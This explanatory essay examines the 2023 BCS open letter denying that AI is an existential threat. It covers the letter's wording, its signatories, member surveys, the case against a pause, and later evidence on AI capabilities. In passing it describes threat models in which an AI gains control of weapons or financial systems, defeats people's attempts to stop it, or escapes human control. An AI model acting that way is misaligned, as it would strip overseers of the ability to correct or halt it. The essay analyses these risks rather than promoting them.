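# Did UK IT professionals reject AI as an existential threat? The BCS open letter and member survey of 2023

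## What BCS published in July 2023

In July 2023 BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, publicised an open letter to the UK government and industry. It begins with the words "AI is not an existential threat to humanity". An open letter is a text that people sign if they agree with it, and this one was not a poll. BCS put no questions to anyone. The web page where it collected signatures, BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI*, invited readers to add their names and offered nothing to those who disagreed. The 1,374 signatures that BCS had by 14 July are therefore a count of supporters, with no count of opponents to set beside it. (BCS did survey its UK members a month later, but about ethics at work.)

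BCS, still legally named the British Computer Society, is the UK's professional body for computing. Founded in 1957, it is a registered charity with a Royal Charter, and its main aim is to promote the study and practice of computing for the public benefit. It had 70,863 members, including students, at the end of August 2023, according to its *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements*. It also awards professional registrations such as Chartered IT Professional status, which is relevant here because much of the letter is about professional standards.

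An existential threat is something that could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. People might survive such a disaster but permanently lose any say over their own future. BCS did not define the term in the letter, so signatories had to supply their own meaning. Someone picturing killer robots and someone picturing a slow loss of human control over civilisation could take the same statement to rule out quite different things.

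### The two documents BCS was answering

In its press release, BCS presented the letter as a way to counter "AI doom" and mentioned two earlier documents that warned about AI.

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March 2023. In it, the institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released that month. It called on governments to impose a pause if the labs could not quickly agree on one. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 names on 29 March. The letter had 27,565 by 5 May and, according to Aguirre's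 *The Pause Letter* (2024), more than 30,000 a year later.

The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*, a report on the BCS letter, attributes the phrase "existential risk" to the pause letter. The pause letter's opening sentence actually warns of "profound risks to society and humanity". The phrase "existential risk" appears only in the titles of two works in the notes and in the names of some signatories' organisations. BCS (2023) quoted the pause letter's wording correctly in a round-up of its own media work.

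The BBC was not far off on substance. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Either outcome could be existential in the sense given above. But these were questions, asked alongside others about propaganda and the automation of jobs, so a person could sign the pause letter out of worry about propaganda alone.

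The extinction statement is much harder to misread. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released it on 30 May 2023, and it is one sentence long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short text might help. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Bengio and Russell signed both documents. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement.

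BCS disagreed with each of these documents, though over different things. It thought a pause would not work, and its Fellows Technical Advisory Group (F-TAG) had argued this in a paper that May. The Independent's *AI will not wipe us out* described the BCS letter as opposing the call for a pause, but the three sentences that people signed do not mention one. The BCS letter and the pause letter also overlap on regulation. The Future of Life Institute wanted new regulators, audits and liability for harm caused by AI, and it too looked forward to "a flourishing future with AI". The opening words of the BCS letter do, however, seem to contradict the extinction statement directly.

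### From invitation to publicity

BCS began inviting signatures on 7 June 2023, eight days after the extinction statement came out. On the same day, the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* referred to experts who had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do. The shared date may be a coincidence, but BCS had the summit in mind by July, when it described its "positive" letter as coming ahead of the event.

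BCS's *The future of AI*, which contains the letter's text and a selected list of names, gives the only exact count of signatories, 1,374 by 14 July. BCS took the letter to the press the following week. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay ‘nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords’*, wrote on Wednesday 19 July that BCS had published it "on Tuesday", the 18th. BCS's own round-up dates the letter to June, when signing opened. All 1,374 people therefore signed before the July publicity, and probably learned of the letter from BCS itself or from colleagues.

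BCS said it would keep the letter open until 30 July and update the document, but it does not seem to have published a final count. The version on its website in November 2025 still gave the figure for 14 July. Looking back on the letter in autumn 2023, Matheson, a BCS press officer, wrote only of "more than 1,300 experts". In the annual report, the chief executive singles out the letter as an achievement but gives no number. BCS was still inviting signatures on the sign-up page in July 2026. The best available figure is therefore the interim count of 1,374.

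### What the three sentences contain

BCS uses eight of the letter's 72 words to deny that AI is an existential threat. In the same sentence, it promises that AI "will be a transformative force for good" if people make the right "critical decisions" about how to develop and use it. It says Britain can take a leading part in setting standards, both professional and technical, for people who work in AI, with the help of a strong code of conduct, cooperation between countries and "fully resourced regulation". It concludes that "Coded in Britain" could then become a global byword for high-quality and ethical AI.

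These claims are of different kinds. Whether AI could end humanity is a question of fact, though a very hard one. Whether it will do good if people make the right decisions is a forecast. The claim that Britain can lead on standards is a judgement about one country, and the code of conduct and funded regulation are policies to favour or oppose. Accepting one of these claims doesn't require accepting the others. For example, someone could think that AI cannot cause human extinction and also that a code of conduct would be useless.

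Survey designers call this sort of text a double-barrelled statement because it contains several claims but allows only one answer, so agreement does not show which claim a person endorsed. They usually split such statements into separate questions, but people can only sign a letter as a whole or not sign it.

BCS made the difficulty worse by giving two accounts of what signing meant. The sign-up page told people that by adding their names "you agree the UK can help lead and implement international standards" for AI. This explanation did not mention the denial of existential threat, which appears below it in the letter itself. The press release emphasised the denial instead. In it, Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, took the letter to show that "the tech community" does not expect a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords".

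The first of three imagined signatories is a software engineer who thinks talk of extinction is science fiction and is tired of reading about it. She signs because of the opening words and has no strong feelings about "Coded in Britain". Parmar's interpretation of the signatures is right in her case. At least one real signatory sounds much like her. Richard Carter, the founder of a cybersecurity company, told the BBC that the notion of an existential threat was "too far-fetched".

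A hospital IT manager who has never given extinction much thought might sign the letter because it asks for standards and his professional body supports it. He wants the people who build medical software to hold a professional qualification, as doctors do. Hema Purohit, who leads on digital health and social care for BCS, gave the BBC a similar reason, that rules are needed so that developers pay attention to testing and governance. She may also reject the existential threat, but she did not give that as her reason.

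The last of the three is a lecturer who wants a well-funded regulator because she thinks the risks are serious. She may have fraud and discrimination in mind. She may even put the chance of an existential catastrophe at a few per cent, and read the letter's opening words as meaning that it need not happen. She could have signed the extinction statement too without feeling she had contradicted herself. Her answer would differ sharply from the engineer's in a survey that asked for a probability, but each of them counts as one signature in the BCS total.

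A signature is still some evidence of what the signer believed. The denial comes first and is in plain English, and a person convinced that AI will probably kill everyone would be unlikely to sign it. But the total doesn't show how many of the 1,374 held the engineer's view, and the list that BCS published gives names and affiliations but no reasons. The pause letter has the same weakness, as its organisers admitted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023): "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent". For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed some of that letter's early signatories to learn why they had signed.

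### Does the denial fit the condition?

The first sentence also contains a tension, because it denies the threat unconditionally but makes the promised benefit depend on getting "critical decisions" right. The letter does not explain what happens if we get them wrong.

Strictly, there is no contradiction, because AI could fail to be a force for good without being an existential threat. Bad decisions might lead to mass unemployment or unjust automated judgements but not to human extinction. But this reading assumes that the damage from bad decisions has a limit, and the letter gives no reason to think so.

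The denial that AI is an existential threat is in the present tense, so it could also be read as applying only to the AI of 2023. Carter seems to have meant something like this when he said that we are "not in any kind of a position where that's even feasible". On this reading, the denial hardly contradicts the extinction statement, because the Center for AI Safety was writing about "advanced, future AI systems".

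The most charitable reading, to my mind the

 most natural one too, lets the condition govern the whole sentence. AI is not bound to be an existential threat, because the outcome depends on human decisions, and competent people working under proper rules can make those decisions well. This fits the rest of the letter, which is all about standards and regulation, and it fits Parmar's hope that "licensed and ethical professionals" will create and manage AI. It also brings BCS surprisingly close to the extinction statement, whose signatories likewise thought that the right action could reduce the danger.

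Signatories could read the sentence as conditional, but BCS did not use the letter that way. Its press release opens with a call to recognise AI as "a transformational force for good not an existential threat to humanity", which omits the "if", although the full text appears further down. Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, treated the letter as a rebuttal, crediting it in the annual report with "dispelling the notion" that AI poses an existential threat.

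## Who signed, who was surveyed, and what the numbers show

Parmar's claim that the letter represents "the tech community" depends on who signed it, and BCS has named only a small share of the signatories. Its selected list has 55 names, or 4% of the 1,374, and includes only signatories who agreed to appear on it. The list also looks unfinished. The first 40 names are in no obvious order, and the other 15 run alphabetically from Ahmad to Ewart. BCS named four more signatories in its press release, three of whom have surnames that come later in the alphabet.

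### The names on the list

Eleven of the 55 state that they hold a post at BCS, including Parmar and Sharon Moore, the chair of its Council. The chairs of its specialist groups on AI, information security, ethics and software testing also signed, as did Adam Leon Smith, the chair of F-TAG. Four of the eleven help run the software testing group, which suggests that the invitation spread through BCS's own committees. The number of signatories with BCS posts is probably higher than eleven, since Purohit, who leads on digital health for BCS, is listed only as a "Technologist".

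Eighteen signatories have FBCS or MBCS, the letters for BCS fellows and members, after their names. Others are surely members too (Parmar is listed without the letters), but signing does not seem to have required membership, and BCS has not said how many of the 1,374 signatories were members.

Only six people mention AI in their job title or affiliation. They include Ansgar Koene, who leads on AI ethics and regulation at the accountancy firm EY, and Max Bramer, an emeritus professor of IT who chairs the BCS group on AI. A seventh, Alan Bundy of Edinburgh University, is a professor of automated reasoning, a branch of AI. The press release adds Austin Tate, another Edinburgh AI professor, and Scott Cadzow, who chaired a European standards group on securing AI. Job titles understate the group's expertise in AI, because several of the academics study it under another heading. But none of the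 55 lists an employer that was building the most powerful models, whereas the heads of three such companies had signed the extinction statement.

Some signatories are not IT professionals. Polly Curtis is a journalist who ran the think tank Demos, Luciano Floridi is a philosopher, and Camille Baker is a professor of interactive and immersive art. Not all of them are in the UK, either. Jamil Ahmad gives a university in Islamabad as his affiliation, and Jacquie Hughes worked for Neom, the Saudi development project. BCS calls the signatories "technologists and thinkers", which describes them well.

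The 55 are not a cross-section of UK IT professionals. They are not a cross-section of the 1,374 signatories either, because BCS selected them from those willing to appear, so we cannot infer that a fifth of all signatories held BCS posts. None of this counts against the signatories' judgement, since a philosopher may well have thought harder about existential threats than a database administrator has.

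### What 1,374 signatures can show

In the press release, Parmar said that the people "who signed our statement" expected AI to become a "trusted co-pilot" and not the Terminator. That is a fair description of the signatories if we set aside their mixed reasons for signing. A few lines later he said that the letter "shows the tech community doesn't believe" in the nightmare scenario. This second claim is about a far larger group, most of whom had not signed the letter.

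The letter had 1,374 signatories, and BCS had about 70,000 members. Even if every signatory was a member, about 98% of the membership did not sign. BCS members are also only some of the people who work in technology in the UK.

We can't tell what the other 98% thought. Some may have disagreed with the letter, and others may have agreed but not bothered to sign, or never seen the invitation. Nearly opposite opinions among members could have produced about the same number of signatures. If 90% of members rejected the existential threat and one in 46 of them signed, BCS would have collected about 1,370 signatures. If only 10% rejected it, but felt strongly enough that one in five of them signed, BCS would have collected about 1,400.

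The letter alone is compatible with anything from about 2% to 100% of members agreeing with it. The share could be even lower than 2%, because some signatories may not have been members or may not have meant to endorse the denial that AI is an existential threat.

Over a thousand people with some connection to technology publicly rejected the idea of an existential threat, or at least signed a text that began by rejecting it, only weeks after famous researchers had warned of extinction. Their signatures are good evidence that the warning did not have everyone's support, but they are not evidence of which side was larger.

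### The ethics survey

BCS's ethics specialist group did survey members that summer, but on a different subject. It sent an online survey to all UK members, and 1,304 people completed it between 10 and 29 August 2023. *IT professionals urge Rishi Sunak to make AI ethics a priority* (Landi, 2023) reported the first results on 28 September, five weeks before the AI safety summit. BCS published the full paper, *Living with AI and emerging technologies*, after the summit. Neil Gordon, one of its four authors, chaired the ethics group and had also signed the BCS letter.

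BCS published results for seven questions. The table gives the main figures, including the ranking of sectors from the first release, BCS (2023).

| Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|
| UK government taking a lead on global ethical standards | 88% called it important |
| An organisation's reputation for ethical use of technology, when deciding whether to work with it | 90% called it important |
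| Requiring organisations to publish policies on ethical use of AI | 82% in favour, 5% opposed outright |
| Technologists showing their ethical credentials through professional standards | 81% called it important, 5% not important |
| Sector most in need of ethical standards for AI | Health and care 24%, defence 16%, criminal justice 13%, banking 13%, education 12% |
| Facing an ethical challenge at work in the past year | 19% yes, 69% no, 12% not sure |
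| Employer's support in dealing with the issue | 41% of those who answered had none, 35% had informal support |

None of the seven questions is about existential threat, human extinction or losing control of AI, and we can't infer respondents' views on those subjects from their answers. An engineer who finds the idea of extinction absurd and one who is very worried about it could both want the government to lead on ethical standards and prefer an employer with a good reputation.

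BCS ended its September announcement by mentioning the open letter "signed by 1300 experts", and just below that it gave the number of survey respondents as 1,304. The first figure is a rounded count of signatures, and the second is a count of completed questionnaires. Some people may be in both, but BCS has not said how many. When the full paper came out, Parmar told the trade publication Tech Monitor that many people were "wrongly convinced that AI will turn out like The Terminator". The survey has no figures on this, though he may have been right.

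The results are more useful on ethics at work, though some need careful interpretation. BCS asked how important it was that the government take a lead on standards "in AI and other high-stakes technologies". The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2022) advises asking about only one concept at a time, but this question covers AI and an undefined group of other technologies. It was also easy to agree with, because respondents did not have to give anything up. The 82% support for compulsory ethics policies is more informative, since a legal requirement would create work for respondents' own employers.

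The paper is misleading about how many members had faced ethical challenges. It notes that 69% of respondents had not faced one in the past year and infers that "about a third" of BCS members had. But the remaining 31% includes 12% who weren't sure. Only 19%, or about 250 people, said yes. BCS used the correct figure in its key findings but used the larger one to argue that ethical challenges are "virtually unavoidable" over a career.

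The figures on employers come from a still smaller group. BCS says that 41% of "those who responded" to that question had no support, but not how many people responded. Tech Monitor took the respondents to be the people who had faced a challenge, which makes sense because nobody else had an issue to raise. If all 250 or so of them answered, about 100 had no support. BCS adds that 13% of those without support, which would be about 13 people, had been threatened with dismissal, faced disciplinary action or left their roles. Tech Monitor gave the 13% as a share of respondents, which a reader could take to mean about 170 people. Thirteen such cases are still a reason to protect whistleblowers, as BCS recommends, but too few to show how common such treatment is.

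### Why the usual margin of error does not apply

For a random sample of 1,304 people, the margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points, meaning that about 95% of random samples this size would give a result within 2.7 points of the true figure. The usual formula is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people and p is the share who gave a certain answer. The 2.7-point figure assumes that p is one half, which gives the widest margin.

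The formula works only if participants are chosen at random. BCS invited all its UK members, and the 1,304 who responded were self-selected. The response rate was about 1.9% if all of the roughly 70,000 BCS members were in the UK, and somewhat higher if some lived abroad. People who care about ethics at work had more reason to answer a survey about it, and the formula does not account for that.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 42,000 of 70,000 members, or 60%, thought it important for the government to lead on ethical standards, and the other 28,000 did not. If 2.7% of the first group and 0.55% of the second replied, BCS would have received about 1,290 replies, 88% of them in favour. The survey result would be 28 points too high, ten times the supposed margin of error. Doubling both response rates would shrink that margin but leave the result at 88%.

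An AAPOR task force (2010) examined online panels of volunteers and concluded that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "is misleading". Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, was still quoting that verdict at the association's conference in May 2026. BCS wrote to its whole UK membership instead of using a panel, so its case is slightly different. But AAPOR (2016) sees a similar difficulty even in random samples when many people fail to reply, because researchers then have to assume that their estimates are roughly unbiased, and readers have little means of checking. To its credit, BCS did not attach a margin of error to the ethics results.

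The survey still provides some evidence of members' views. If members were evenly split, supporters would have to have been about seven times as likely to reply as everyone else to produce the 88% result. That seems a large difference, so a majority of members probably did want the UK to take a lead. The finding that 19% had faced an ethical challenge is less reliable. If those members were twice as likely to reply as others, the true figure would be about 10%.

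### Other BCS polls

BCS does not appear to have polled its members about existential threat in 2023. Its other survey that year had 717 respondents and closed on 5 January, according to BCS's *Survey notes* (2023). It covered business priorities, professionalism and the government's record on technology.

The closest survey evidence is about jobs. At the AI safety summit in November 2023, Elon Musk told Sunak that "there will come a point where no job is needed" and that "the AI will be able to do everything". BCS asked its members about this claim in its annual survey, which 810 people answered between 1 December 2023 and 12 February 2024. According to BCS's *Elon Musk is wrong that no jobs will be needed* (2024), published at the end of February, 72% disagreed and 14% agreed, including 5% who agreed strongly. The rest were unsure.

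This poll was about jobs. It is relevant to existential threat because many people who fear AI expect it to become at least as capable as humans, and most of these respondents seem to have doubted that it would be able to do everything. But AI might be dangerous even if it can't cut hair, one of the jobs respondents thought safe for now. It could also take over all work without harming anyone. Musk's statement also combines two claims, so someone might accept that AI will be able to do everything and still disagree with him, because people will want human nurses or need wages to pay for food.

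BCS used a large language model to summarise the respondents' comments, and *Can the AI do everything* lists the themes the model found. One is a fear that AI might develop beyond human intelligence and lead to "a loss of control and potential societal upheaval". So at least some members had the kind of worry that the BCS letter dismissed. BCS does not say how many, and the number cannot be estimated from a machine-made summary of optional comments. Parmar said in the press release that tech professionals are "far more concerned" about ordinary AI, such as systems that assess people for credit. This also goes beyond the published results, which do not compare the two worries.

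Later polls were no closer to a representative sample. In April 2024 BCS asked members about the coming general election and deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made fakes of real people. BCS (2024) told them in the invitation that it would share their views with the media, government departments and opposition parties, which gave members with a point to make more reason to reply than those without one. BCS's *Deepfakes a major risk for the general election* reports that 65% of the 1,200 respondents feared that fakes would affect the result.

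In November 2024 BCS asked its members what kept them awake at night, and 1,061 people responded. *Tech priorities survey overview 2025* (Runciman, 2025) reports that cybersecurity came first, named by 36% of IT leaders and 27% of other professionals. AI came second, named by 13% of leaders and 21% of other professionals; the latter figure had been 17% a year earlier. These answers could cover any concern about AI, from delayed software projects to existential risk. Some respondents wanted AI development to slow down until people understood it better, while Runciman, writing for BCS, wanted to address "unwarranted fears".

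These five surveys, on different subjects, each drew between 717 and 1,304 replies. The BCS letter, which non-members could also sign, drew 1,374 signatures in just over five weeks. That is only slightly more than the number of replies BCS got when it asked members about ethics at work, so the total may reflect how many people usually respond to BCS as much as how strongly the signatories felt about existential threat.

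## The reasoning behind the letter and how it was received

BCS gave no argument in the letter for its claim that AI is not an existential threat. The closest thing to one is a paper that F-TAG, its technical advisory group, wrote in May 2023, which BCS published as *Helping AI grow up without pressing pause* in answer to the pause letter. Penketh, reporting on a BCS panel discussion, credited F-TAG with both the paper and the open letter, so the paper is probably the best guide to BCS's thinking. But the paper is about whether to halt AI development and does not discuss human extinction.

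### The case against a pause

F-TAG thought a pause was unrealistic because some companies, criminal groups and countries would ignore it. They could then get ahead in developing AI for harmful purposes, while everyone else lost time in tackling problems such as climate change and disease. Adam Leon Smith, the chair of F-TAG, told the panel that the main reason was that "we didn't believe anyone would stop".

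Events soon gave Smith some support. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, had launched an AI company by the time BCS publicised its own letter in July. The Future of Life Institute wanted governments to step in if the labs would not agree to a pause, but F-TAG doubted that governments would agree either. Opinion among researchers may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though favouring a pause does not mean expecting everyone to keep to it.

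The point about lost research is weaker, because F-TAG described the proposal as a pause on "all AI research and development" when the institute had asked only for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Hospitals could still have used AI to read scans, and biologists could still have used it to predict the shapes of proteins.

F-TAG proposed instead to manage the risks through independent audits, health warnings, professional registration and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It admitted that nobody was yet accredited to audit AI, and that a formal scheme was unlikely for at least 12 to 18 months. The pause letter had asked for at least six months, so accredited audits, F-TAG's main proposed safeguard, might not have been available until well after a six-month pause had ended.

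Even if F-TAG was right on every point, and a pause was therefore a bad policy, AI could still be a threat. A government might decide against a curfew during an epidemic because nobody would obey it, but the disease would be just as deadly. If anything, F-TAG's reasons are grounds for more worry, because a dangerous technology is worse if nobody can stop it, and criminals can gain much from more powerful AI only if it can do serious harm.

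BCS presented the two claims together when it publicised the letter. In a statement that Taylor quoted in Fortune, it said it had previously called a pause "unrealistic" and argued that it would help bad actors. This doesn't support the letter's opening words, though a reader could easily think it does.

### Could language models reason?

F-TAG also made a technical argument that does bear on whether AI is a threat. It described large language models as text-processing software that captures relationships between words but not between their meanings. In its view, they "do not represent a significant improvement in reasoning ability" and only seem to reason because people readily see human qualities in machines. F-TAG was not sure that rapid progress would continue, and it called the idea that "too powerful" AI might emerge within six months, "or even six years", "somewhat misleading".

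F-TAG did not connect this to extinction, but an AI system would probably need to reason well to outwit humanity. If language models cannot reason and nothing better is coming, there is little to fear for now. The evidence was already rather old, however. F-TAG cited a 2020 article on GPT-3 for the claim about meaning, and its example of dangerous advice, in which a chatbot told a mock patient to kill themselves, also involved GPT-3. OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-4 two months before the paper came out.

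By late 2026 the premise about reasoning had failed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. In its original results, the length of tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Long tasks usually need many connected steps, which a model could hardly complete by only seeming to reason.

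Results in mathematics support the same conclusion. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The contest requires full proofs, so an answer that only sounded like a proof would not have scored. The danger depends on what the models can do, even if philosophers can still argue about whether they understand what they are doing.

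Progress has been uneven. Newsroom America reported that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the largest gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because they can train a model by rewarding correct answers. F-TAG's doubts are better supported for work that depends on judgement.

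They do not hold up on the pace of progress. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

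The six-year period F-TAG gave runs until May 2029, and F-TAG never defined "too powerful", so nobody can strictly say it was wrong. But it is hard to see now what was misleading about raising the possibility.

Because the premise about reasoning is false, anyone who still rejects the claim that AI is an existential threat needs a different reason. This does not by itself show that the claim is true. A model that can prove theorems might have no dangerous aims, and people might keep it under control if it did.

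### What the signatories argued

The signatories who spoke to the BBC mostly talked about benefits. Hema Purohit, who had contributed to the F-TAG paper, mentioned systems that spot signs of heart disease or diabetes during an eye test. Sarah Burnett, who wrote a book on AI and business, described robots that kill weeds with lasers. These are good reasons to want AI, but they have no bearing on whether it could also be catastrophic, just as the benefits of vaccines have no bearing on whether biology can be used to make weapons.

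Richard Carter thought the idea of an existential threat too far-fetched. He compared ChatGPT to a knowledgeable but excitable 12-year-old. That was a reasonable view of the chatbot he was using, but it is weak evidence about later ones. He also wanted to keep people involved in decisions so that somebody would be accountable if a catastrophe happened, which suggests that he did not rule out every kind of catastrophe.

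Parmar argued more generally to the panel that there is always a person involved, and "this is the one who switches off the computer". At the same event, Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, worried that people would grow comfortable with AI and watch it less closely. The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) similarly lists overreliance as one possible route to disaster, in which people hand more and more control of critical systems to AI until they can no longer do without it. They could still switch it off in principle, but the consequences would be terrible. Parmar's reassurance was also conditional, since he said that we would be in good shape "so long as" AI assisted people and did not replace them.

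Two of the academics who signed the letter had already written about the question at length. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2022), in *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, agreed that humanity would be in deep trouble if an ultraintelligent machine appeared, but saw no reason to expect one. He thought such a machine was merely a logical possibility, and compared it to Bertrand Russell's imaginary teapot orbiting the sun, which nobody can disprove but nobody should believe in. He pointed out that exponential growth often levels off, and said that today's machines have no more intelligence than an abacus, which has none, so combining them would not create any. He called the fear "irresponsibly distracting" when 2.2 billion people lacked safely managed drinking water.

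Floridi said the position would change if something in computer science made such a machine "even remotely plausible". The progress since then may meet that condition. His other main idea, that machines can act effectively without being intelligent, is less comforting than he seems to have intended, because a system that pursues a goal effectively could do enormous damage whether or not we call it intelligent.

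Bundy (2017), in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, argued that AI systems are brilliant in a narrow area and useless outside it. The program that beat the world champion at Go could do nothing else and needed a human to move the pieces. Alan Bundy, professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, worried more about stupid machines than clever ones because people might trust them too far, for example by relying on a medical program to diagnose a disease it does not cover. He wrote that this threatens individuals "but not humanity". He did not rule out general intelligence in machines, but he had seen too many cycles of hype to expect it soon.

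Communications of the ACM, which had published Bundy's article, later printed a letter objecting that his few examples did not give the full picture and that recent progress made general AI imaginable. Later developments have supported that reply more than the article, because the leading systems are now general-purpose models, and the same model can write software and work on a proof.

Bundy did accept that a stupid machine could threaten humanity if people let it launch weapons of mass destruction. His example was the American missile defence plan of 1983, under which a computer would have had to respond to an attack within seconds. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for missiles, and only human judgement had prevented retaliation. So a prominent signatory of the BCS letter had himself described how AI could endanger humanity without superintelligence,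 through a bad decision about its use.

### How sure should anyone be before dismissing the threat?

Floridi and Bundy both put the burden of proof on those who warn of disaster. Huw Price, a philosopher, and Matthew Connelly, a historian who directed Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, put it on those who dismiss the warning. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied to an editorial in the journal *Nature* that had called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. The paper is dated 22 July, four days after BCS publicised its letter, but does not mention BCS.

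Price and Connelly start from a rule of safety management: the worse a possible failure, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to avoid sending home the few who are having a heart attack. Commercial aviation, by their estimate, has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. They suggest this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species.

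The limit is far stricter than everyday usage. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in 1,000 might well call it far-fetched, yet that is 10,000 times the limit. With eight billion people alive, a chance that size means eight million expected deaths. To dismiss the threat in Price and Connelly's sense, BCS would have needed to show that the chance was minute, not just think it unlikely.

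Floridi had already attacked this kind of reasoning. If "better safe than sorry" is a sufficient argument, he wrote, you should carry a wooden stake in case you meet a vampire. Price and Connelly have an answer, because they also tell decision-makers to listen to experts, and leading AI researchers were warning about AI while no comparable experts warn about vampires. But the aviation figure is hard to apply to AI, because nobody can count how often advanced AI wipes out a species the way we count plane crashes. No amount of evidence could show that the risk was below one in 10 million, so the rule is more useful as a warning against confident dismissal than as a test. It does not show that the threat is real either, and Price and Connelly said they were not taking sides.

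Their argument applies to BCS at least as well as to Nature. They thought influential institutions had a special duty of care because no body yet existed to assess the risk. BCS is a chartered professional body, and it was addressing the government directly. They also rejected the idea that we must choose between addressing present and future harms. Smith came close to that idea when he urged the panel to "stop focusing on what AI might do" and look at the harm it was already causing, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, in which a change to an algorithm led to more than a thousand children going into foster care. That harm was real, but it isn't evidence about whether AI could cause human extinction.

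### The press and Parliament

Journalists covered the letter widely but rarely scrutinised it. The BBC pointed out that none of the signatories was as well known as Musk or ran a major AI company. This matters because the heads of those companies know the most about unreleased models. But the Government Office for Science noted that they also have a motive to make their technology sound powerful, since that attracts investment.

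Taylor wrote in Fortune that the signatories strongly disagreed with the "doomsday predictions" of Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Altman had said that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us". But he was describing what could happen if things went wrong, and people who expected good results only "if we get critical decisions" right could have agreed with him.

PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter* was blunter, calling the letter "almost ridiculously short", more like a memo, and without anything concrete to support its claims. This is fair, though the extinction statement is even shorter and offers no evidence either. No named critic seems to have replied to the letter in detail, perhaps because it contained so little to respond to.

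The letter had little visible effect in Parliament. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), published on 31 August, cites the extinction statement but not the BCS letter in its passage on the "existential challenge". The timing may explain this, as the committee had sent the report to be printed on 19 July, the day after BCS took the letter to the press. The MPs quoted people on both sides and did not say how likely the threat was. They wrote that if it was a possibility, the government needed to protect national security. They also warned against seeing AI as something that creates "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions", a warning F-TAG would have welcomed.

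The committee quoted the government's white paper of March 2023, which called existential risks "high impact but low probability". The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. In the resulting paper, it found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, although many experts thought it very unlikely. To pose such a threat, a model would have to gain control over important systems, such as weapons or finance, and defeat people's attempts to stop it. The office said the paper was not a statement of government policy.

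Ministers, MPs and government scientists all left open the possibility that AI poses an existential threat. Taken literally, BCS's denial ruled it out. If BCS meant only that good decisions can prevent a catastrophe, its view was much closer to theirs.

### The British debate in 2026

On 8 January 2026 the House of Lords debated a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control. Several peers quoted the extinction statement and one quoted the pause letter, but nobody mentioned the BCS letter (Hansard, 2026). Lord Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and ban its development in the UK. He cited the film *Ex Machina* to dismiss the idea of pulling the plug, whereas Parmar had blamed films for many people's fears. Baroness Bennett was sceptical, and said a growing number of experts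 doubted that language models could ever reach human-level intelligence. Lord Leong, replying for the government, did not call AI an extinction threat, but said ministers were preparing for the possibility of rapid progress.

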